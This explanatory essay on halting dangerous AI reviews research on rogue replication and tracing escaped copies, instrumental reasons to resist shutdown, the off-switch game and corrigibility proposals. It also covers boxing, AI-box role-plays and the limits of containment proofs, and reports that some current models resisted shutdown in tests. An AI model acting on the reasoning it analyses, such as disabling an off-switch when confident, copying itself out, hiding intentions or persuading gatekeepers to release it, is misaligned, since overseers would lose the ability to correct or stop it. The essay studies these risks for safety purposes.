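Removing a copy requires knowing which machines it is running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), another MIRI paper, lists this among the abilities that governments would need in an emergency. It mentions tracing the system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. It also suggests tools that recognise AI-written text, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output.

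Each method depends on the system leaving traces. An IP address may lead to another hacked machine that only relays messages. Text detectors make mistakes, and even when they correctly identify AI writing, they don't show where the AI is. Whoever runs a stolen copy might be able to remove the watermark.

Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic case in which the system has spread to a limited number of data centres, which people can easily locate and switch off. In their pessimistic case, many copies are running on consumer hardware or across a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They conclude that tracking down such an AI could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

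The pessimistic case is more plausible for small models than for large ones. Even the 298-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would fill the main memory of about ten gaming computers with 32 gigabytes each. If those computers were in different homes, they would have to pass intermediate results over the internet for every token, which would make the model slow and produce steady traffic. A botnet might manage this, but would be a poor substitute for a server with eight GPUs. If somebody built a dangerous model that fitted on one home computer, the pessimistic case would become much more realistic.

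Another approach is to track the chips, so that investigators at least know where to look. Barnett and colleagues say that governments could follow shipments from manufacturers and distributors, inspect data centres, and gather AI chips into a small number of registered sites. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or carrying out inspections, but they give chips that can securely report their own location the lowest of their three readiness ratings.

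Chip records would still have gaps. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says that smuggled chips may not appear in any formal records, and that governments may refuse to include chips in secret military data centres. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide, but a single server with eight GPUs is easier to hide because it draws only about as much power as a few electric ovens. A list of chips also doesn't show what each one is doing, so investigators would still have to tell the rogue copies apart from ordinary customers' work on the same kind of hardware.

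Publishing a model's weights makes this even harder. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, it may be running legitimately in thousands of places, and Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from using it. If a developer has shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it very hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

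### The dispute over rogue replication

In rogue replication, an AI system would keep itself running without human help by acquiring computing power, copying its weights there, and adapting when people tried to shut it down. METR, an American organisation that tests what AI agents can do, examined this idea in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It found no decisive barrier to such systems multiplying on a large scale, and thought authorities might struggle to shut down a population spread across many hidden groups of chips. METR was analysing what future systems might do and did not claim to have seen rogue replication happen.

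*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. That is too strong as a general claim, because a system that copies itself reliably could still die out if people removed the copies faster than it made them. The survey also argues that copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference would come to replace the others, much as in natural selection. But selection requires differences between copies, and exact copies of the weights have the same abilities. The argument is stronger if copies retrain themselves or receive different instructions.

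Sceptics within AI safety doubt that replication alone would matter much. An escaped system would have far less hardware than the leading companies, which would keep building better models. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as those models while using a small fraction of the companies' chips. Its position might also get worse, because manufacturers and governments would presumably be more careful about who received new chips once they knew about the threat. On this view, an AI that could take over with stolen chips would already have to be so capable that replication was not the main problem.

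Others reply that even a system that could not take over might be hard to eliminate. An AI with roughly human abilities might organise itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. Governments have often failed to eliminate insurgent groups and criminal hacker networks completely, even with great effort. Those groups depend on people, who talk, make mistakes and get arrested, while a mostly autonomous AI would rely on fewer people who could expose it.

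Escaped copies could also take away the option of slowing down. Governments could order companies to pause AI development if it became too dangerous, but an escaped system would ignore the order and might go on improving. The sceptics' argument relies on the companies staying ahead of it, which a pause would prevent.

The sceptics' point about falling behind is weaker for a superintelligence. If the escaped system were the most capable AI in existence, the companies might have no better system to use against it. It would still be short of hardware, although it might get more out of each chip or persuade someone to give it access to more. The main uncertainty in the dispute is probably how much it could do with the hardware it got.

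Evidence about actual models is limited. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found that leading models can do simplified versions of many of the tasks involved in replication, but cautions that this does not show they could replicate under real-world conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, said that models could not yet reliably complete some key steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

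In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". The two studies they assessed on the subject gave conflicting evidence. Their review covered models released up to mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. Better evidence may be hard to get because the most realistic test would be to let a model try to spread across the real internet, which no responsible researcher would do.

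## Why a capable system would have reason to prevent its own shutdown

An AI system that had already copied itself to other computers would be much harder to stop, but it would need a reason to make the copies, and many people doubt that a machine could have one. Inverse reported that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, told an audience at New York University that AIs won't care about being switched off because they lack humans' self-preservation instinct. Animals evolved to fear death because those that avoided it left more offspring, and computers did not evolve this way.

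But as Russell argued, the system needs only a goal that it can't achieve once it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he claimed that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, and would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro (2016) put the reasoning more briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, arguing that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off.

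Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do "if you're dead". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot always succeeds if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of delivering the coffee from 90% to 100%. But people might catch the robot tampering with the switch and turn it off for that. If the chance of this is more than 10%, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. A very capable robot with the same goal could be less likely to get caught, and so have a reason to disable the switch, perhaps after hiding its intentions until it was sure to succeed.

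A system's reason to avoid shutdown can have little to do with fear. In an experiment cited in a 2026 paper by Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers rewarded game-playing programs only for encountering unfamiliar things. Dying just sent the programs back to the beginning of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the beginning had become too familiar to earn them much reward.

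In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This threat gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley adds that future AI agents might make promises or threats, copy themselves to other servers, or block people's access to their power source.

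The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His thesis of instrumental convergence covers staying in operation, gaining resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's present goals. He combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee goals that people would like.

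Bostrom added that an agent has this reason to survive only if its own future actions would help achieve its goal. If a copy of the system were pursuing the same goal elsewhere, the original might let a flood destroy its data centre. Operators who expected it to defend the building could be watching for the wrong behaviour.

Some goals give a system no reason to resist shutdown. A robot whose only goal is to do what its owner currently wants loses nothing by stopping when the owner tells it to. The argument therefore depends on how many goals, like fetching coffee, do give a reason to resist, and on which goals developers would actually produce.

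### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about how many goals give an agent reason to seek power in simplified worlds. Such a world has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. The agent knows exactly how the world works and always chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time. Its power in a state is roughly the average reward it could obtain from there across many possible reward functions.

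A small example shows why such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In this example, shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose any of 99 others. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers to stay on in 99% of cases. Swapping rewards also shows this. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, exchanging shutdown's reward with that of any of the other 99 outcomes produces a reward function that makes staying on best. The theorems extend this kind of counting to more complicated worlds in which one choice keeps more options open than another.

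This is a proof about all possible reward functions, but developers don't pick one at random and could deliberately look for one of the 1% that favour shutdown. The theorems also don't show what goal, if any, a trained AI would end up with. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later showed that the tendency doesn't require the agent to choose perfectly, but Turner has since warned against treating the results as forecasts about trained systems.

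In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality makes these agents more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or leave them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and gaining resources. He concluded that these findings support Bostrom's prediction of a catastrophe weakly at best.

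Part of Gallow's result still counts in favour of resisting shutdown, because an agent that is off has no later choices. Gallow is right that a slight bias among random goals doesn't make a disaster likely, but defeating an off-switch takes much less than causing a disaster.

Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, objected in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be under some baseline. On another, the action must fit the goal in the right way. Sharadin argued that neither account supports Bostrom's conclusion.

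One reply is that the coffee robot needs no general theory of promotion, because it only has to compare its chance of success with the switch working and with the switch disabled. But that comparison depends on the details of one goal and one situation, so it doesn't support the claim that nearly every goal gives the same result. The better reply to both philosophers is that developers don't choose goals at random. They want systems that finish long tasks without supervision, which a system can't do if it is switched off halfway. They also want systems that obey, so the dispute becomes whether they can get both.

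All of these arguments assume that an AI pursues goals consistently. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities). A superintelligence able to carry out long plans would presumably come closer to pursuing goals consistently, but nobody has shown how close.

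### The off-switch game

The coffee robot resists shutdown because it treats its goal as certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines what would happen if a robot aimed to do what was best for a human but was unsure what that was.

In their game, the robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, for a payoff of zero; or propose the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

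Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, she will approve the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving its off switch alone.

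Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the human is rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could turn out either way. A rational human presses the switch only when the plan is bad, and in those cases the robot is better off stopped, by its own standards. A lightning strike that shut the robot down, however, would be as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the robot would have reason to guard against it.

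Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

Waiting for the human's decision is worth more than the 7 expected from acting only if e, the chance that she errs, is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she is less reliable than that, the robot expects to do more good by ignoring her. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so it gains by disabling the switch if there is any chance that she will err.

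A robot that starts out uncertain can become more like the certain one as it learns. With the same values of +10 and −20, it will wait only if the human error rate e is below 2p/(1 + p), where p is the probability that the plan is bad. The error rate it will tolerate falls from 18% when p is 10% to about 2% when p is 1%, and to about 0.2% when p is 0.1%. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly what people want, but if it has become confident and is wrong, the switch stops working in the case people installed it for.

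Assuming a fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, because people often notice a disaster more easily than a minor nuisance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, which makes deferring more attractive to the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) added a first step in which the human tells the robot something about her preferences. It again found that a robot facing a fallible human will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain.

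It isn't always right for a system to defer to a person who wants to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. The example is uncomfortable when applied to a superintelligence, because the gap in understanding between it and its operators might be as large as the gap between an adult and a toddler.

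A robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful plan, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision. If it has other sources of information, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

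### Errors, mishearing and private information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers make a mistake. CIRL is the mathematical framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a minus sign in the robot's reward formula has been changed to a plus. The formula contains an unknown quantity representing the human's preferences, and half the time that quantity makes the plan harmful. The error and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, and the plan then does 50 units of damage. The average loss is therefore 2.5 units, which is more than the 2 units the human could gain at best.

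Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The robot is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but under its faulty formula carrying on is good whatever they are, so nothing she says about them can change its decision.

Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-coded the robot to obey the button, which worked, and the human could expect to gain 0.9 by being cautious. But when Carey gave the robot a route around the place where the button could be used, the faulty robot took it and the expected loss returned. He argued that designers should want a shutdown system that works as long as one small, checked part is correct, because they are unlikely to get everything else right. That seems the right standard for an emergency switch, since it is there to deal with mistakes.

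Neth, a philosopher, found a problem even when the programmers make no such error. In his example, adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to +90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises that to 40.5 if Alice's answer is certain to be accurate. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

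The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the task of writing down human preferences correctly. Neth's example shows that they would still have to give the robot sensible starting beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. With bad starting beliefs, Rob could be sure that Alice wanted something terrible and treat her objection as a misunderstanding.

Rob might also refuse to listen. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid information because the information might be misleading. A well-designed machine should also allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly,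 and even a small chance of this can make it rational to turn down free information in some situations.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. They kept the human perfectly rational and gave both players exactly the same interests. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the deletion program suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

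| Her system | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which program it has. Her best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs the old-version program without asking and asks only about the new one. The old-version program then yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, and she approves the new-version program only on 2.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint strategy therefore has the AI bypass her half the time.

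According to Garber and colleagues, the AI can safely leave the decision to the human if it can tell her everything it has observed, including which program it has. But they found that giving her somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the AI defer less often.

Bypassing the human in this example does no harm, and she would want the AI to do it, but she could no longer count on having the final say. This matters more with a superintelligence, which would know much that its operators didn't and might not have time to explain it all to them. It would also tend to be confident and to regard them as error-prone, so it could easily fail to meet the conditions under which the off-switch game guarantees deference.

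### Designing a system that accepts correction

Developers could also try to design a system to accept shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the usual incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to a crafty employee who prevents every attempt to fire them by using legal technicalities or manipulating people.

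Soares and colleagues wanted a system that shuts down when somebody presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. Any other systems it builds should have the same property, and it should otherwise do its job. It is very hard to set a reward for shutting down that produces this behavior.

Suppose a system expects to earn 100 points by finishing its task. If its designers offer 50 points for shutting down when someone presses a button, a press leaves it 50 points worse off, so it has a reason to block the button. If they offer 150, it gains 50 from a press and has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Offering exactly 100 makes the system indifferent, but if it later finds a better way to do the task and expects to earn 120, it would gain 20 by staying on.

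Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which automatically adjusts the compensation so that it always equals the utility the system would have expected from continuing. The system then has nothing to gain or lose from the button being pressed, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Carey showed that a simple version is fragile. The system leaves the button alone if avoiding it would bring a slight net loss, but if it can gain slightly, for instance by reusing the button's parts, it gets round the button and people lose control.

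MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work by Soares and colleagues, said that no proposal yet met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open". Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) claimed the first complete formal solution. Nayebi first proved that no single reward function can meet all the requirements across a class of environments where the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or reach disasters that its reward function wrongly scores as good.

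Nayebi's alternative uses five scores. The highest-ranked rewards waiting for human approval, and the others reward keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He sets the weights far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for failing to wait for approval. If the system learns the scores slightly wrong, the upper limit on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the error.

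This answers the mathematical problem better than a single tuned reward does, but it doesn't show how to make a large AI model choose its actions by these five scores. Developers now mostly shape a model's behaviour through training and then test the result, so they can't write the ranking in directly. Nayebi also proved that no procedure can tell, for every system that somebody has tampered with, whether it will ever stop being corrigible, although a check over a limited period is possible.

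### Removing the preference for staying on

The philosopher Thornley proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is so difficult. Roughly, they show that agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. More patient agents, which care more about the distant future, will give up more now to influence whether they are still running then.

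One of the harmless-looking conditions is that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping this condition. People often lack a preference without being indifferent. For example, an extra dollar of salary in one career probably wouldn't settle the choice for someone torn between becoming a doctor and a musician, though it would if they were exactly indifferent.

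Under Thornley's proposal, an agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it could earn either 10 or 12 points before a shutdown at noon, it would choose 12, but it would have no preference between earning 12 points before a shutdown at noon and 100 before a shutdown at midnight.

Now suppose the agent could spend one point to make the midnight shutdown more likely. The agent would then have 11 points instead of 12 if the shutdown came at noon, and 99 instead of 100 if it came at midnight. Spending the point leaves the agent worse off either way, so under a further rule that Thornley adds, it won't do so. An ordinary agent would spend the point because it prefers being shut down at midnight to being shut down at noon.

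This proposal is more robust than Armstrong's indifference, which a tiny gain can upset, but it relies on resistance always having at least a small downside for the agent. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated grids to behave roughly as the proposal requires. Nobody knows whether the same training would work on a highly capable general system, or whether the gaps in its preferences would last once it began to reason about them.

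### Giving the system shutdown as its goal

A more drastic idea is to give the system the goal of shutting itself down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argued that such a system would push its own off-button if given access to it. The goal would also act as a tripwire, because a system that had worked out how to escape human control would use that ability to shut itself down.

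It is hard to get useful work out of a system whose goal is to be shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one, and putting the off-button just out of reach. A system of modest ability can't reach the button, so it does the work, but a dangerously capable one can reach it and shut itself down.

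For example, developers who didn't want a system to gain free access to the internet could set up a web page that shut the system down the first time it visited, and tell the system about the page. If the system ever found a way onto the open internet, its best move would be to visit the page immediately.

A system whose goal was to shut down would have no reason to avoid a flood or a power cut, and might even have a reason to cause one. Conitzer notes that it could choose a terrible way of stopping, such as blowing up the world, or could first build other powerful AIs to make sure its shutdown succeeded. He would therefore make a quick, harmless shutdown part of the goal, but people would then again have to specify exactly what they wanted.

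Soares and colleagues also objected that a shutdown-seeking system would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this isn't so serious. A system that can press its own button has no need to threaten anyone. But Conitzer's arrangement depends on keeping the button out of reach most of the time, and threats might be the system's best option during that time. Conitzer would deal with this by making sure any system good enough at manipulation could also reach the button, for instance by solving puzzles that require the same skill but are easier than manipulating a person.

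Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, and is frank about how much the proof assumes:

- Every dangerous set of abilities must have a weaker version that is already enough to reach the button.
- Developers must test a system at that intermediate level before they build anything stronger.
- The tested system must press the button immediately.
- People must then stop building more capable systems.

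The last assumption may be the least realistic. A company whose valuable system kept switching itself off would be tempted to move the button further away and try again. The third could fail too, since training might produce a system that only appeared to have the intended goal. Conitzer gives the example of a system that had earlier learned to complete every objective it receives. It might put off the shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, and make major changes to the world along the way. He presents the scheme as a safeguard to use alongside others, which is reasonable because it could help even if it worked on only some dangerous systems.

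### Tests of current models

In controlled tests, some current AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown, while others have complied. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, calls shutdown resistance one of several "basic drives" that AIs are beginning to exhibit. That claim goes further than the test results. A drive in Omohundro's sense would show up in many situations because it serves the system's goals, but a test only records what a model did in one artificial situation. The model may have been following a badly worded instruction, persisting with a task because its training rewarded finishing tasks, or imitating the many stories about rebellious machines in its training text.

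Clearer instructions or further training might stop a system from resisting shutdown if it resisted out of confusion. They would be less likely to work on a superintelligence that understood its situation and had a goal that shutdown would interfere with, because it would still have the same reason to resist.

Shutting down on request is also weak evidence that a model is corrigible. The model may have no long-term goal that shutdown would interfere with. Or it may comply because people would probably catch it if it resisted, which is why the clumsy coffee robot left its switch alone.

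## Sealing the system off and the limits of isolation

If nobody can be sure that a capable system would accept being shut down, its operators could keep it where it cannot prevent shutdown. Researchers call this containment, or boxing, which means sealing a system off physically and electronically so that it can affect the world only through approved channels. The best-known part of such a box is an air gap, meaning that the machines running the system have no network connection to the outside. Operators would also keep those machines in a locked room with a circuit breaker by the door.

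As long as the system stays isolated, force should be able to stop it. People know where it is, there is only one room to flood or blow up, and the system has had no chance to send its weights elsewhere. The room could be small, because a model like Mistral Large 4 runs on one server with eight GPUs. But training such a model takes thousands of chips. If it might become dangerous before training ends, the developer has to seal off a whole data centre, along with every backup of the weights.

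### Question-answering systems and containers

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a boxed system that only answers questions, which they call an Oracle AI. It could explain why a bridge design keeps failing, but it couldn't order steel or email the contractor. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

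In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy considered how to build an isolated environment for an AGI. They acknowledged that people can easily interrupt existing software by powering down the hardware, and described containment as essentially the problem of making this work on a system that understands its situation.

In one example, developers train a very capable AI to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, so they can set the score to the largest number its counter can hold, about 2.1 billion. An AI that found the same bugs might notice that the software around the game could record an even higher score, which would give it a reason to break into that software too.

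Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that blocks unapproved communication, keeps the system's records accurate, and lets developers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. They also wanted tripwires (automatic checks that shut the system down if it misbehaves) that the system can't remove or study in detail. An air gap alone limits communication, but it doesn't stop a system from falsifying test results or altering the machine it runs on. The person at the circuit breaker relies on those results to decide when to cut the power.

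Developers also need to test a system to learn whether it is dangerous, and the test may be dangerous if the system is capable enough. The container therefore has to be secure against a system much more intelligent than its builders expect. A later paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), reported that every major software isolation product it examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. It proposed combining several different barriers with alarms, so that a system couldn't escape through a single flaw. It presented containment as a way to test and develop systems that would eventually be safe without it, for instance because they were corrigible, rather than as a long-term solution.

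### Why a sealed system can still affect the world

A sealed system is useful only through its outputs, and people act on those outputs. Suppose a drug company asks an oracle for an Alzheimer's treatment and gets a recipe for a new molecule. Once chemists make the drug and doctors prescribe it, the oracle has affected millions of people without any network connection.

Operators could restrict the system to yes-or-no answers, as Yampolskiy has proposed. This would effectively prevent it from copying out its weights, because each answer carries only one bit. At one answer a second, Mistral Large 4's 8.4 trillion bits of weights would take about 266,000 years to transmit. But the restriction does little about bad advice, because the system needs only one bit to tell the company falsely that the drug is safe.

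The restriction would also make the system much less useful. Babcock and colleagues class containment measures as light, medium or heavy according to how much they burden the developer. Putting the off-button somewhere accessible is a light measure, whereas limiting the system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy because it severely restricts what people can do with the system and makes it harder to study. Babcock and colleagues doubt that competitive projects would accept the heavy measures that earlier researchers had proposed.

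A better approach is to ask for answers that people can check without trusting the system. A small program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and a faulty proof fails however clever its author is. Drug trials are a weaker check because they take years and can miss harm that appears later. The only way to check advice on how to win a war may be to follow it. A sealed system could therefore be quite safe and still valuable to mathematicians, but its owners would probably want to ask it other things too.

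### The AI-box role-plays

The people who read the outputs could also let the system out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called MIRI, tested people who were certain they would never do this. He played the AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper had not agreed to release him by the end, after at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let him out.

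Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* also lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin. Corwin had no time limit and approached his subjects himself, while Yudkowsky's subjects had come to him.

These games are weak evidence. The players agreed to reveal nothing but the outcome, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. The volunteers also knew that no real AI would escape. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, one gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and can't walk away early. A laboratory could require several people to approve a release and let any of them leave the conversation. On the other hand, a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and later experiments on persuasion by AI models are a better guide.

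### The proof that no checker can judge every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can reliably determine in advance, for every AI, whether running it would harm anyone. Their argument is based on the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s.

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that can tell which will happen, for any program and any input. Even a short program can be hard to judge. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove since 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A few lines of code could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. The program would stop only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it stops means settling the conjecture.

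Turing's result can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a program called Halts always predicted correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program P and uses Halts to predict whether P would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

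Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the same problem:

1. Suppose that there is a checker called Harm. For any program and input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so running it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
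4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker without running it. If the checker answers "harmful", T stops, and if it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
6. The checker can therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

Suppose T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and the harmful step is opening a dam above a town. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the town was in danger.

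Alfonseca and colleagues connect this result to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, and that at least one action available to it would harm people. They conclude from this that the containment problem is "incomputable".

### What the proof leaves open

The study proves that no single checker can be right about every program. But operators need to know about the particular program they are dealing with, so the proof doesn't support the claim in the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, that control would be "fundamentally impossible".

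The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this objection soon afterwards in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which gives the example of an easily predictable program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

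The proof's definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy must stop the system whenever there is reason to predict harm, and must let it act otherwise. An operator who cares mainly about safety can drop the second requirement. The checker could then also return "don't know", and the operator could refuse to run anything that didn't get a clear pass. The program with the dam would get a "don't know" and stay off, without anyone having to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

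Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. But a cautious checker can make all its errors by rejecting harmless programs, and so never approve a harmful one.

Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the study, raised another difficulty in the press release. If the checking program produced no output, people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. The operator could solve this by setting a deadline and not running the AI if the checker hadn't approved it by then.

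Cutting a program's power after an hour stops it from doing anything in the second hour, so the operator doesn't need to predict what it would have done. Engineers can also check, without understanding the AI, that a small piece of software lets only yes-or-no answers through. Yuan (2021) reported that Alfonseca compared human-level AI to people and asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. Prison guards can't predict everything a prisoner will do, but a locked cell usually holds him. When it doesn't, the reason is often a bad lock or a guard's mistake, and failures like these are also the more realistic worries about boxing an AI.

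#### The practical difficulty of verification

Refusing any AI that nobody can verify might rule out every AI that people want to use. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a required property, has worked on train-scheduling programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think this method can't help with a superintelligence that takes in information about the whole world. CSER replies that developers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, but concedes that a complex system may still be unpredictable in practice.

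*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building AIs that always halt, so that an algorithm can determine whether they are aligned (roughly, whether they do what people intend). It notes that halting alone wouldn't make them aligned. For example, current language models do a limited amount of calculation for each token, and developers can cap the number of tokens, so every answer ends. But nobody can prove from the weights that the answer will be harmless, or even define "harmless" precisely enough for a checker to use.

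Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very simple imaginary computers that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 2021 they wrote that about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled all the five-state machines in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which supports CSER's point that people can often decide particular cases. But the proof came about 60 years after the first paper on busy beavers, and each of those machines has just ten instructions, while a large AI model has hundreds of billions of weights.

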